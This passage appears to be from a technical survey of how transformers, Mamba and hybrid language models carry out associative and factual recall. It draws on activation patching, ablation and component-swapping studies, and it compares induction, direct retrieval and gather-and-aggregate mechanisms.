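The patching test first corrupts the key. In the example, the first C becomes another letter, so the final C no longer matches anything and the probability of the answer drops sharply. The test then replaces the representation at one position, between the first and second layers, with the one from the intact run and checks whether the probability recovers.

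- If restoring the value's position (the 3) works, the first layer has already copied C there for the second layer to find. Arora and colleagues call this induction.
- If restoring the query's position (the final C) works, the first layer has already fetched the answer by itself. They call this direct retrieval.
- If restoring the key's position works, nothing has moved yet, and the second layer does the direct retrieval.

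The table gives the average probability of the correct answer, in per cent, for models of width 256.

| Architecture | Intact input | Key corrupted | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
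| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 29.9 |
| BaseConv | 8.5 | 7.8 | 8.1 | 8.3 | 8.2 |
| H3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The transformer and Based (which peaked at 98.9 per cent at width 128) recover completely when the value's position is restored and not at all otherwise. Mamba, DeltaNet and Hyena recover only when the query's position is restored. BaseConv and H3 barely learned the task, so their patching results are not evidence of how they would solve it. The one exception among the Mamba models that learned the task was the model of width 32, which did the retrieval in its second layer.

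Mamba does just as well with one layer as with two, as expected if it needs only one. At width 256, it answered 96 per cent of questions correctly with one layer and 91 per cent with two. Transformers with one layer failed. *HiPPO Zoo* (2026) reports the same failure on its own version of the task, regardless of model size, amount of data or length of training.

### The short convolution inside Mamba

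Patching between layers cannot show whether Mamba's short convolution or its state links the key to the value. Arora and colleagues therefore varied the convolution's kernel size, which is the number of tokens it blends, including the current one, and is normally four. Mamba learned the task with a kernel of four, three or two, but scored close to zero with a kernel of one or no convolution. A kernel of two is the smallest that gives a value's position information about the token before it, which is its key.

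Based also failed with a long convolution in place of its short one. But a short convolution is not enough by itself, since Hyena has one and still did poorly.

The researchers then patched the convolution's output inside trained Mamba models. In nine of the ten models that had learned the task well enough to test, the first layer's convolution carried information about the key to the position of the next key. For the tokens C 3 F, a kernel of four reaches back from F to C, so the output at F can contain both C and 3, and the layer can write them into its state together. In the tenth model, the second layer's convolution carried the key to the value's position, as in a transformer.

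Arora and colleagues conclude that Mamba performs induction after all, with a short convolution making the association and the state handling retrieval. Their definition of induction is looser than the patching test's, because it counts the association wherever the model stores it. By this definition, the transformer and Mamba share an algorithm but carry it out with different components, since the transformer makes the association with a previous-token head instead of a convolution. Comparing the models layer by layer also obscures some of the similarity, because one Mamba layer contains two steps that mix tokens and one transformer layer contains only one.

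### The recall circuit written out

The patching results show where the key's information goes but not how the state finds the right value. Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, worked this out for a simplified Mamba layer without gating, forgetting or nonlinear functions. In the ideal version of their circuit, each token is a vector xᵢ with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. A convolution with a kernel of two makes the previous token available alongside the current one, and the state adds up their products:

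hᵢ = hᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ xᵢ₋₁ᵀ.

Each term is a table with a single 1, in the row of the current token and the column of the previous token. After the sequence A 2 C 3, the state holds the entries "2 follows A", "C follows 2" and "3 follows C". When C appears again, the layer multiplies the state by C's vector, which picks out column C and gives 3. The entry "C follows 2" is useless but doesn't affect the result.

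This table would need a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, which is about 67 million entries for 8,192 tokens. A real model has to compress it. Koren and colleagues' circuit gives tokens shorter vectors that are almost at right angles to each other, so the matching entry still dominates and the others add only a little noise. Koren and colleagues compare this to a hash table, a standard way for programs to store and look up pairs.

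Many different sets of weights can carry out the same computation, so the check that training finds this circuit used products of the weight matrices that stay the same across these sets, rather than the individual weights. One product determines which tokens match, and another determines what the layer outputs. In trained simplified models, the first compared the current token only with stored previous tokens, and the second produced only the tokens that followed them, as the circuit requires. Projecting the compressed state back onto the vocabulary also recovered a recognisable table of the pairs in the input. The simplified model failed completely without its convolution.

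That failure follows from the formula. If each term depends on a single token, the sum is the same whatever order the tokens come in, so it cannot record which value belonged to which key. A full Mamba layer is less restricted because the current token affects how much of the old state survives, so a value could in principle alter the key stored just before it. Koren and colleagues' proof that a convolution-based circuit works does not rule out this alternative.

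### Whether Mamba needs the convolution

Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, found that a full Mamba can perform the recall task without its convolution. They did more than 3,000 training runs on a version of the task with several queries per sequence, in which any token can be a key or a value. The best one-layer Mamba models scored 99 per cent with the convolution and 98 per cent without it. Mamba scored near zero at most learning rates and close to perfect only within a narrow range. A coarse search over learning rates can miss that range and make a component look essential when it only makes training easier.

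In the same experiments, adding a convolution to a one-layer transformer raised its score from 2 per cent to 99 per cent. Adding it only to the keys was enough, while adding it only to the queries made no difference. This fits the induction circuit, in which the key at each position has to include information about the previous token.

Arora and colleagues also tuned the learning rate, so tuning alone may not explain the disagreement. They went through the training data 16 times, compared with 50 in Okpekpe and Orvieto's experiments, and the two tasks differ slightly. Okpekpe and Orvieto did not trace how their models without convolutions link keys to values.

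*Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (Boesch and Wee, 2026) tested this by adding or removing one component at a time. Its models had one layer and a state of 1,024 numbers, and had to recall values from 32 pairs. At a shared learning rate, adding a convolution raised accuracy from 52 to 98 per cent in Gated DeltaNet, a version of DeltaNet that also forgets gradually, and from 15 to 59 per cent in Mamba-2, the successor to Mamba. Boesch and Wee then tuned the learning rate separately for each model. Gated DeltaNet without a convolution rose to 87 per cent, which left a gap of only 13 points, but Mamba-2 without one never exceeded 17 per cent.

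The convolution's importance depends on both the architecture and the tuning. The Mamba-2 result is less certain than the other because Boesch and Wee used their own implementation, which scored 59 per cent, while the official version scored 87. They found that other components matter less once a model has a convolution. In RWKV-7, another recurrent model, a rule for removing old entries from the state added 32 points without a convolution and 3 with one. Comparing Mamba, which has a convolution, with a recurrent model that lacks one can therefore give a misleading picture of the recurrence itself.

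### Keys and values that are not adjacent

In ordinary associative recall, the value always comes immediately after its key, which suits a convolution over the last few tokens. Natural language is less regular. Arora and colleagues give the example "John had chicken and Mary had pork. The chicken was eaten by", where the answer is "John" and the distance between "John" and "chicken" could easily vary. They built a second task, associative treecall, to include this variation.

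A randomly generated grammar produces each sequence as a tree. Every rule expands a symbol into at most five others, and the last of these is the parent of the rest. The model receives the resulting string, then one symbol from it, and has to output that symbol's parent. The symbol and its parent may be adjacent or several tokens apart. The grammar makes some pairings more likely than others, so a model can answer some questions without using the sequence, and corrupting the key lowers performance less than in the first task.

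Mamba matched or outperformed every other architecture at every width. The mechanisms were broadly the same as on the first task. The transformer and Based used induction, and so did BaseConv, which had failed on that task. The remaining models mostly used direct retrieval.

When the researchers removed Mamba's convolutions, it still reached 93.4 per cent at width 256, ahead of Based at 92.2 per cent, and patching now restored the answer mainly at the value's position. Without convolutions, Mamba had learned induction in two layers, as transformers do. Its first layer must have used the state to bring the two symbols together, since no other component could. The state can therefore make associations without the short convolution, which makes Okpekpe and Orvieto's result more plausible. The same architecture can also learn either direct retrieval or two-layer induction, depending on the task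 and on whether an easier mechanism is available.

Some of the performance on this task came from memorising the grammar. When the researchers kept 20 per cent of the possible question and answer pairs out of training, the transformer of width 256 scored 96 per cent on familiar pairs and 68 per cent on new ones. Patching showed much the same mechanisms on both sets of pairs, except in BaseConv, where induction was weaker on the new pairs.

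### Why a fixed state limits copying

*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener et al., 2024) proved that a fixed-size state limits how much a model can copy. Suppose a model must repeat a string of three tokens, each drawn from an alphabet of four. There are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible strings, so telling them apart takes 6 bits. A 5-bit state has only 32 possible values. After reading the string, the model's output depends only on its state, so it can produce at most 32 different copies and must get at least half of the strings wrong.

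Copying a random string of L tokens from an alphabet of D generally requires about L log₂ D bits of memory, and better training cannot reduce this. A fixed-size state can still hold a long string. For example, a state of 1,000 32-bit numbers holds 32,000 bits, and a token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 15.6 bits, so the state has room for roughly 2,000 tokens.

A transformer avoids the limit because its stored keys and values grow with the text. Jelassi and colleagues constructed a two-layer transformer that copies by a generalised form of induction. It takes the last n tokens it has written, finds where they occurred in the input and outputs the token that came next. This fails only if the same n tokens occur twice. To test whether trained transformers do something similar, they planted repeated runs of tokens in the input. Accuracy held up for repeats of up to four tokens and fell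 from five onwards, as expected if the model looks up about five tokens at a time.

They also compared transformers and Mamba models with about 160 million parameters. The transformers needed about a hundredth as many training examples to learn to copy strings of up to 300 letters. In another task, models had to find a short sequence in a text and output what followed it. State space models did poorly on texts longer than those in training when the sequence to look for came after the text, but generalised perfectly when it came first. This shows how much their performance depends on memory, since a model given the sequence first only has to remember it and watch for it.

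The bound does not explain the results in Arora and colleagues' table. Their 32 pairs contain 64 tokens of at most 13 bits each, or 832 bits in total, which would fit into 26 numbers of 32 bits each. A Mamba layer about as wide as their largest stores thousands of numbers. *Direct access attention* (2026) reports 8,448 numbers for a width of 264.

Models don't pack information that tightly, though. In the circuit that Koren and colleagues describe, the stored pairs overlap and interfere with each other. They derived an approximate formula for how often a layer of the simplified kind recalls the right value:

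p ≈ Φ(√(DN / (n + N)) − √(2 ln V)).

Here D is the model's width, N is the number of state entries per channel, n is the number of pairs, V is the vocabulary size, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 32 pairs, 8,192 tokens and Mamba's usual N of 16, the formula gives a 50 per cent chance of success at a width of about 54 and a 98 per cent chance at about 120. Arora and colleagues tested a range that includes these widths, so interference is more likely than the number of bits to be the constraint there. For large vocabularies and many pairs, the required state grows in proportion to n log V, and Koren and colleagues prove that no fixed-state model can improve on this rate.

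In experiments, the formula predicted accuracy well for simplified models, and full Mamba models followed a similar curve with somewhat higher capacity. *Transformers are SSMs* (2024), which introduced Mamba-2, also found that recall improved as the state size N rose from 16 to 64 and then 256. Mamba-2 did much better than the original Mamba with the same N, so state size is not the only difference that matters between these models. The paper leaves the reason open.

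### Failures that come from training

A model may fail at recall because its architecture cannot do it or because training did not find the solution. The second may have happened in Arora and colleagues' experiments, where DeltaNet scored 85 per cent at widths 64 and 256 but only 56 per cent at width 128, although a wider model can do anything a narrower one can.

Boesch and Wee gave models only four pairs, followed by irrelevant tokens and then the query. All 45 runs of three recurrent models scored at chance, about 2 per cent, while a transformer scored 100 per cent. Memory size could not be the reason, because recurrent models of this kind had handled 32 pairs in the earlier experiment. Gradual forgetting did not fit the results either, since the models did just as badly on the shortest sequences as on ones four times longer.

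The researchers then changed only the training, varying the distance between the pairs and the query from one batch to the next. A bidirectional Gated DeltaNet with convolutions now solved the task in seven of ten runs, and a forward-only version solved it in five of ten. On sequences of 512 tokens, training failed in all six runs when the distance increased gradually on a fixed schedule, but succeeded in all six when the distance increased only while the model kept answering correctly.

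A model can fail a recall task because of how it was trained rather than because of its architecture, so failure alone is weaker evidence about the architecture. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) tested a transformer, a recurrent model and a hybrid on a synthetic recall task. It reports that the recurrent model struggled and attributes this to the model's bounded state. That may be right, but the model would also have struggled if it had needed different training. The same may be true of the low scores of Hyena and H3. Success combined with patching is stronger evidence because it shows that an architecture can learn a particular mechanism, though it might also learn others.

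### How far the findings extend

Researchers can explain small models with a completeness they cannot achieve for large ones. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained a recurrent network with 100 units to report whether the number of ones in a sequence was odd or even. From its activations they extracted a finite automaton, a set of states with a rule for moving between them. During training, states that required the same future answers merged until only a finite number remained, at which point the network began to answer correctly on sequences of any length. It was trained on sequences of at most ten symbols but worked on sequences of 10,000. Koren and colleagues come closest to explaining recall this completely, but only in a simplified Mamba.

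The drawback of a task built to require one mechanism is that it also encourages that mechanism. Arora and colleagues trained their models only on this task and computed the loss on a single token per sequence. A language model has to predict every token and learn much besides recall, so it may learn a different solution. For example, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) found an induction-like mechanism in Mamba models trained on natural language, unlike the direct retrieval that Mamba learned in the simple recall task.

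Models can also learn narrow solutions to synthetic tasks. Boesch and Wee report that their training method also worked on recurrent models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, which they had converted from transformers. All the converted models that learned to recall fell to chance on tokens not used in the recall training, so they had not learned a general method of copying.

Many newer designs also solve plain associative recall too easily for the task to tell them apart. *The Effect of Layer Ordering in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) therefore uses a phone-book version in which each name and number spans several tokens. A convolution over four tokens cannot join a long name to its number in one step, so this version would be a harder test of whether short convolutions replace previous-token heads.

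## Recall mechanisms in pretrained recurrent and hybrid language models

Researchers have also studied the internal mechanisms of full-size state space and hybrid models trained on ordinary text. Most of this work concerns in-context recall, which it traces to a few components whose roles resemble those of components in transformers. Researchers disagree about how close the resemblance is.

### Gather-and-aggregate heads

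State space models match transformers on many tests of knowledge but do much worse on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, unless they train for much longer. Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) investigate why in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*. On MMLU, a model has to answer with a letter from A to D, so it must find the right answer and retrieve its letter from the prompt. The paper compares MMLU with six knowledge tests that score the probability a model assigns to the full text of each answer, which requires little retrieval.

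Removing layers from the end of Llama-3.1-8B, a 32-layer transformer, gradually lowered its scores on knowledge tests. Its MMLU score held steady until layer 17 was removed, then collapsed. In the shortened model that ends with layer 17, removing layer 16 alone did similar damage. With just one attention head kept in each of these two layers and the other 62 disabled, the model still scored 66 per cent on MMLU. Disabling either of the two remaining heads reduced that score to about 25 per cent, the level expected from guessing, while the knowledge score stayed at 39 per cent.

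The two heads work in sequence:

1. The gather head, in layer 16, condenses each answer option into its last token. The line break at the end of an option attends to the other tokens of that option, so its position comes to hold a summary of, for example, "B. Access Point".
2. The aggregate head, in layer 17, works at the last position in the prompt, where the model has to answer. It attends to the four summaries, gives most weight to the one for the correct option, and copies that summary's content to the last position.

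A single head is this important only in the pruned model. Bick and colleagues also gave the intact Llama a list of 20 words paired with numbers and asked for one of the numbers. It answered correctly 85.6 per cent of the time with all its heads, 76 per cent without the gather head and 62 per cent without the aggregate head. Disabling ten retrieval heads lowered the intact model's MMLU score from 68 to 62 per cent, and disabling twenty lowered it to 38 per cent. The intact model evidently has other heads that can do the same job, which the pruning had removed.

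### The same two stages in state space models

A state space model has no attention heads, but researchers can still calculate how much each earlier token contributes to an output. Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, write the output of a Mamba-2 layer at position t as

yₜ = Σ (aₛ₊₁ ⋯ aₜ)(Cₜ · Bₛ) xₛ,

where the sum runs over all positions s up to t. Token s stores a value xₛ under a key Bₛ, and the current token looks it up with a query Cₜ. The factors a make older entries fade. Everything in front of xₛ acts as an attention weight, although no softmax sharpens the differences between tokens. The original Mamba allows a similar calculation for each of its many narrow channels.

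Bick and colleagues used these weights to look for gather and aggregate heads in two state space models, Llamba-8B (built from Mamba-2 layers) and Falcon-Mamba-7B (which uses the original Mamba design). They pruned both models as they had pruned Llama, keeping only a few heads or channels in the two critical layers. They then forced these to follow the proposed pattern, in which gather heads combine tokens only within an answer option and aggregate heads read only from the options' final tokens. MMLU accuracy did not fall, so these heads don't need any other connections between tokens.

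The next table shows what happened to the pruned models' MMLU accuracy, in per cent, when the researchers removed one stage or both.

| Model | Both stages | Gather heads removed | Aggregate heads removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.3 | 24.4 | 25.6 | 25.6 |
| Llamba-8B | 58.9 | 42.2 | 38.0 | 29.8 |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 52.3 | 35.9 | 39.4 | 25.0 |

If the aggregate heads work on what the gather heads produce, neither group should help much alone. This is true of Llama. In Falcon-Mamba, however, the gather channels alone raise the score by 14 points compared with having neither stage, and the aggregate channels alone raise it by 11. Together they raise it by 27, barely more than the sum of the separate gains. The ablations therefore give little sign that one stage depends on the other in Falcon-Mamba, perhaps because earlier layers also do some gathering. The masking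 experiment is better evidence for the two-stage mechanism there.

The attention-like patterns of both state space models are smoother than Llama's. Their gather heads pick up tokens from outside the answer option, and their aggregate heads also give weight to the summary token's neighbours. Bick and colleagues attribute this blurring to compressing the past into a fixed-size state. It also seems to make each head less effective. The pruned Llama needs only one aggregate head to reach 98 per cent of its MMLU score, while Llamba needs two to reach 95 per cent and Falcon-Mamba needs four to reach 86 per cent.

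Bick and colleagues also argue that state space models spread retrieval over many weak heads, because disabling 30 heads in the intact Llamba-8B lowered its MMLU score only from 60.7 to 58.1 per cent. But they chose those heads by their effect on recalling pairs from a list. None of the three Llamba heads that mattered for MMLU in the pruned model is among the 50 that rank highest on that recall test, so the small loss may mean that they disabled the wrong heads.

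To find out whether poor aggregation causes the low MMLU scores, they built another version of Llamba by training each layer separately to imitate the corresponding Llama layer. This version scored 64 per cent on the knowledge tests, close to Llama's 69, but only 33 per cent on MMLU, against Llama's 67. They then put Llama's layers back one at a time. Most replacements made little difference or did harm, but restoring layer 17 raised the MMLU score to 50 per cent. Restoring only the main aggregate head in that layer raised the score to 44 per cent, and adding a second head brought it to 50.

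A single attention head therefore closes about a third of the gap, and two close half. The experiment shows that a Mamba-2 layer is bad at imitating these particular heads, but a state space model trained from scratch might organise recall in a way that suits its architecture better.

### The induction circuit in Mamba-130M

Wang and colleagues traced induction in Mamba-130M, a 24-layer model trained on ordinary text. They used path patching, a form of activation patching in which the replaced activation can influence the output only along chosen routes. The inputs were random sequences of the form A B … A, with the two occurrences of A between 8 and 128 tokens apart. They made the altered input by replacing B with a different token.

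Replacing the state that layer 17 had built up just before the second A lowered the model's logit for B, the raw score that a softmax turns into a probability, by between 8 and 10. No other layer's state had an effect much above 2. Of the inputs to layer 17's state, only the one at the token after B mattered. That input comes from the short convolution, and changing either A or B at the entrance to the convolution lowered the logit for B by a similar amount.

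Layer 17 thus joins A and B with its convolution, stores the pair in its state, and retrieves B when A appears again. Wang and colleagues conclude that Mamba and transformers implement the same induction algorithm, with the convolution replacing the previous-token head. They compared the circuits qualitatively and did not measure their similarity.

They call the delay in storing the pair the "off-by-one" pattern, because information about B enters the state one position late. The architecture doesn't require this delay, since the convolution at B's own position already covers both A and B, so the layer could store the pair there. They do not know what causes the delay, which also appeared when they gave the model the indirect object identification task, where each name entered the state at the following token.

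### Do transformers and state space models recall differently?

In Arora and colleagues' experiments, transformers learned induction, while Mamba usually learned direct retrieval. Bick and colleagues instead found the same mechanism in both architectures. They attribute the conflict to differences in experimental set-up, since Arora and colleagues used shallow models and synthetic tasks, while Bick and colleagues studied pretrained language models on natural benchmarks.

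Mamba-130M provides a check on this explanation because it is a pretrained language model. Its induction circuit looks much like those in the small Mamba models, which would be unexpected if training on natural text produced the two-layer mechanism. In Mamba-130M and nearly all the small models, the convolution carries the key to the position just after the value, and a single layer can join the pair and retrieve the answer. Training on natural text therefore does not by itself remove the mechanism found in the synthetic setting.

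The test input may matter more than the training. Wang and colleagues used random tokens, as Arora and colleagues did, and a pair of adjacent tokens fits inside a convolution that covers four. An answer option such as "B. Access Point" with its line break is usually too long, so an earlier layer would have to condense it first. The same Mamba model could then use one layer for adjacent pairs and two for answer options. The small models offer some support for this, since Mamba learned a two-layer form of induction on Arora and colleagues' second task when they removed its convolutions. Testing one pretrained model on both kinds of input would be a more direct check.

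Much of the remaining disagreement is about the level of description. Gathering and aggregating means combining nearby information at one position and later selecting that position from a distance. Induction also fits this description, since a previous-token head gathers a segment of two tokens and an induction head selects it. Mamba's circuit fits too, since the convolution gathers and the state selects. Arora and colleagues' patching test is more specific because it locates the information after the first layer, and its result differs between the architectures. After examining the inside of the Mamba layer, they too concluded that it performs induction, using different components, so the two groups largely agree about the algorithm.

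The evidence that separate architectures arrive at gather-and-aggregate independently has a further weakness. Llamba's developers distilled it from Llama-3.1-8B, training it to imitate that model. Its critical heads are in layers 16 and 17, exactly where Llama's are, so it probably inherited the mechanism. Falcon-Mamba was not distilled from a transformer, and its critical layers, 35 and 36 out of 64, are at about the same relative depth as Llama's, which suggests convergence. But if Llamba did inherit the mechanism, Falcon-Mamba is the only independent case among the pure state space models that Bick and colleagues examined, and its ablation results fit the two-stage account least well.

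### Which layers do the retrieving in hybrid models

Hybrid models could use either attention or recurrent layers for recall. Bick and colleagues studied Zamba2-7B, which has six Mamba-2 layers for every attention layer. They selected nine attention heads important for MMLU and stopped them from reading anything at the final position, but left them unchanged at earlier positions. The MMLU score fell from 64.3 to 34.9 per cent, while the knowledge score stayed at about 70 per cent. Since the intervention blocks only the last step, it shows that this model relies on attention for aggregation.

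In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) disabled all attention in two sizes of RecurrentGemma and in Jamba-Mini-1.6, then asked the models to find a piece of information hidden in a long, irrelevant text. All three scored zero, even when the prompt contained the text and question twice. Michalak and Abreu concluded that the recurrent layers contribute nothing to retrieval. However, their ablation shows only that these models need attention to retrieve information. The recurrent layers might still prepare something that the attention layers use.

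Other ablations also indicate that retrieval depends mainly on attention. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) reports that in Qwen3.5, a family of hybrids, attention contributes more to answering retrieval questions and the recurrent layers contribute more to predicting ordinary text. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) describes a hybrid made from Llama-3.2-1B by keeping 20 attention heads and converting the other 492 into state space heads. Eleven of the 20 attention heads were critical for retrieval, compared with five of the 492 state space heads. This difference is partly due to how the hybrid was made, because the developers chose to keep the 20 heads that had mattered most for retrieval in the original model.

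Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, separated the two kinds of memory without disabling any layers. They had Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B read a context, then erased either the attention layers' stored keys and values or the recurrent layers' state before asking the question. The models kept 64 to 98 per cent of their accuracy at looking up items from a dictionary or list when they had only the attention memory, but got nothing right when they had only the recurrent state.

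The result reversed when the context contained an instruction to answer in a particular language. The recurrent state alone preserved 70 to 80 per cent of the models' success in following the instruction, while the attention memory alone preserved about 1 per cent. Models with only the attention memory could still name the requested language when asked, but they replied in English.

Erasing one memory leaves the model in a condition that never arises in normal use, so Afendulev and colleagues also combined the attention memory from one context with the recurrent state from another. In at least 99 per cent of cases, the answer's content came from the first context and its language from the second. This is good evidence that, in these models, the attention layers hold the facts that the model looks up. But the recurrent layers still process the question normally in all these experiments, so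 they could also help direct the lookup.

### How recurrent layers direct the lookup

Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, found that recurrent layers direct the attention layers' retrieval. They gave Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0 models a dictionary of eight pairs and a question such as "What is the value of mango?". In Qwen3.5-9B, an attention layer that they call the reader finds the matching entry, and the three recurrent layers just before it, the "address block", determine which entry that is. The researchers ran the model on two prompts with the same dictionary but different keys in the question, then replaced the address block's output at the final position in one run with its output from the other. The model then answered the other prompt's question in 99 per cent of cases. Replacing the output of any other recurrent block in the same way had no effect.

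The address block contributes mainly to the reader's query rather than its keys. When Zeng and colleagues computed the query without the block, the reader picked the right entry only about half the time, but it still did so every time when they computed the keys without the block. The block's information comes from its recurrent state, since copying that state from one run to the other just before the final token also redirected the answer in 99 per cent of cases.

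Ordinary ablation would have missed the address block's role in Qwen3.5-9B. Removing the block left accuracy at 100 per cent because later attention layers compensated, even though the share of the reader's attention on the right entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06. In smaller models with less redundancy, removing the corresponding block cut accuracy to 13 per cent (Qwen3.5-0.8B) or zero (Granite 4.0 1B).

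The two families use different recurrent layers, Gated DeltaNet in Qwen3.5 and Mamba-2 in Granite, and their developers trained them independently. Zeng and colleagues tested whether the address blocks are interchangeable by replacing one model's block with the other's. They fitted linear maps to translate between the models' internal representations and left both models' weights unchanged. As a control, they made the same replacement with the inserted block's recurrent computation switched off. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

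| Receiving model | Block taken from | Intact | Block removed | Foreign block, recurrence off | Foreign block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0 1B | Qwen3.5-0.8B | at least 99 | 1 | 28 | 92 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Granite 4.0 1B | at least 99 | 30 | 28 | 95 |
| Granite 4.0 7B | Qwen3.5-9B | at least 99 | 0 | 18 | 94 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, cut off after the reader | Granite 4.0 7B | 75 | 35 | 21 | 46 |

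Three of the four exchanges restored most of the lost accuracy. The fourth did worse, probably because Granite 4.0 7B splits the job between two blocks separated by an attention layer. A part from one network worked inside another, which is much stronger evidence of a shared computation than showing that two networks have similar parts, as circuit comparisons usually do. The evidence covers only a simple task and two recurrent designs, and it doesn't show that a pure transformer builds its queries in the same way.

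Zeng and colleagues compare their circuit with gather-and-aggregate. They suggest that the reader does the aggregating and that the first recurrent block, which the model cannot do without, resembles a gathering step. The second comparison is doubtful because retrieval stayed perfect when they replaced that block with a linear map applied to each token separately. The block therefore does not need to combine tokens on this task, and some other part of the model must tie each value to its key. The address block has no counterpart in Bick and colleagues' account, which describes what the aggregate head reads but not where its query comes from.

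The circuit also changes with model size. In Qwen3.5 models with up to 9 billion parameters, one address block guides all the main readers. In the versions with 27 and 35 billion parameters, different blocks guide different readers, so no single block can redirect the answer. Moving all of these blocks together redirected 98 per cent of answers in the 27-billion version and 75 per cent in the 35-billion version.

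### Lookups that take two steps

Some questions require the model to infer what to look up. Suppose a story says that Alice owns a ball and, separately, that she is in the garden. To give the ball's location, the model must first find Alice, whom the question doesn't mention. Kale and colleagues studied such questions in twelve models, including transformers and several kinds of hybrid. They copied the residual stream at the final position from the model's run on one story into its run on another. In the first story, Alice is in the office. In the second, Alice is in the garden, and the line that gave her location in the first story is replaced by one saying that Bob is in the kitchen. If the copied vector already contains the answer, the model should favour "office". If it contains the key "Alice", the model should favour "garden", and if it only points to a line of the prompt, "kitchen".

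In every model, the vector acted as a key up to a late layer containing attention, which turned it at least partly into an answer. The lookup thus seems to happen in the same place in transformers and hybrids, but how many layers it is spread over varies with the architecture. Hybrids that alternate attention and recurrent layers spread the conversion over the equivalent of about two attention layers, compared with three to eight in models with attention in every layer. In Nemotron-H, attention does 95 per cent of the conversion, although only four of the 28 layers that move information between tokens are attention layers. Further swaps in four hybrids showed that the outputs of recurrent layers help carry the key to the attention layer that uses it.

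Recurrent layers can also retrieve some information themselves. Kale and colleagues replaced the memory of the recurrent layers after a hybrid's last attention layer with one in which Alice and Bob had swapped places. In four of seven hybrids, this shifted the answer towards Alice's new location. The effect was largest in Nemotron-H, where the swap multiplied the odds of the new location against the old one by 2.7. With attention working normally, the swap did not change which answer ranked first. This may be why Afendulev and colleagues, who counted correct answers, saw no retrieval from the recurrent state, though they also tested different models.

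Architecture does not determine which hybrids have this second route. Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 has it, but the 12-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA pruned and distilled to make it does not. Michalak and Abreu's claim that recurrent layers contribute nothing is therefore too strong for hybrids in general. It may hold for RecurrentGemma, one of the three hybrids in which Kale and colleagues found no such retrieval. RecurrentGemma's state is a vector that each token updates entry by entry, so it has no stored keys for a query to match.

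### Factual recall in Mamba

Recalling facts stored in the weights is a different problem, because the model has to associate a subject with something that isn't in the prompt. In transformers, Meng and colleagues found that patching points to the middle-layer MLP blocks at the subject's last token. Patching also suggests that attention in later layers is involved, at the last token of the prompt. Mamba has neither MLP blocks nor attention. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) tested whether it follows the same pattern by comparing Mamba-2.8b with Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of the same size.

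They ran each model on prompts such as "Michael Jordan professionally played", then on the same prompt about Pelé, and patched activations from the first run into the second. For each activation they calculated the indirect effect,

IE = (p_patched − p_altered) / (p_original − p_altered),

where p is the probability of the original answer, here "basketball". An effect of 1 means that the patch fully restores the answer. Averaged over 400 facts, patching Mamba's residual stream had strong effects in the same two places as in transformers. Up to layer 46, the vector at the subject's last token mattered and the one at the end of the prompt hardly did. After that layer, the effect at the end of the prompt jumped to 1.

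The components of Mamba and transformers match less closely. The output of Mamba's state space module matters only at the end of the prompt, as attention does in transformers. But no component of Mamba specialises in the earlier place, as MLP blocks do in Pythia. The gate comes closest, but although its effects are concentrated there, they are very weak. When Sen Sharma and colleagues blocked individual routes through the layer, the matrix that writes the layer's output into the residual stream mattered most in both places.

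They also changed facts by editing a single weight matrix, using a method developed for transformers. The edits worked across a range of early and middle layers with any of three matrices, and worked best with the output matrix. Given Hase and colleagues' results for transformers, such edits are weak evidence about where a model stores its facts, but they show that a practical editing method also works on Mamba.

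Two other comparisons gave similar results for both architectures. For some relations, such as that between a person and the sport they play, a linear function of the subject's representation can replace the rest of the model's computation. This function gave the right answer for more than half the facts in 10 of 26 relations in Mamba and 11 in Pythia. The researchers also blocked information in Mamba from passing from chosen tokens to later ones, and found that information about the subject passes to later tokens mainly in layers 43 to 48. Attention allows researchers to cut the link between two particular tokens, but they could not do this in Mamba because the convolution and the nonlinear function after it mix neighbouring tokens before they reach the state. Their map of information flow in Mamba is therefore coarser than those available for transformers.

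*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) also found that the middle layers of a 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba contribute significantly to recalling stored knowledge. In the two hybrids it examined, attention dominated this kind of recall too.

Sen Sharma and colleagues suggest that the training task causes the shared pattern. A model that reads from left to right cannot identify a subject until it reaches the subject's last token, and from then on it can use what it has learned about that subject. Any architecture trained to predict the next token would therefore benefit from recalling facts at that point. The comparison between Mamba and Pythia cannot confirm this, because both were trained on that task. Separating the effect of the task from other causes would require a model with a different training objective.

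## Matching internal features between architectures

Tracing a circuit takes so much work that researchers have compared only a handful of abilities between transformers and state space models. Comparing features is much faster, because a program can check hundreds of thousands of them while the models process a single text. But this comparison measures only which activations rise and fall together.

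### Correlating features in Pythia and Mamba

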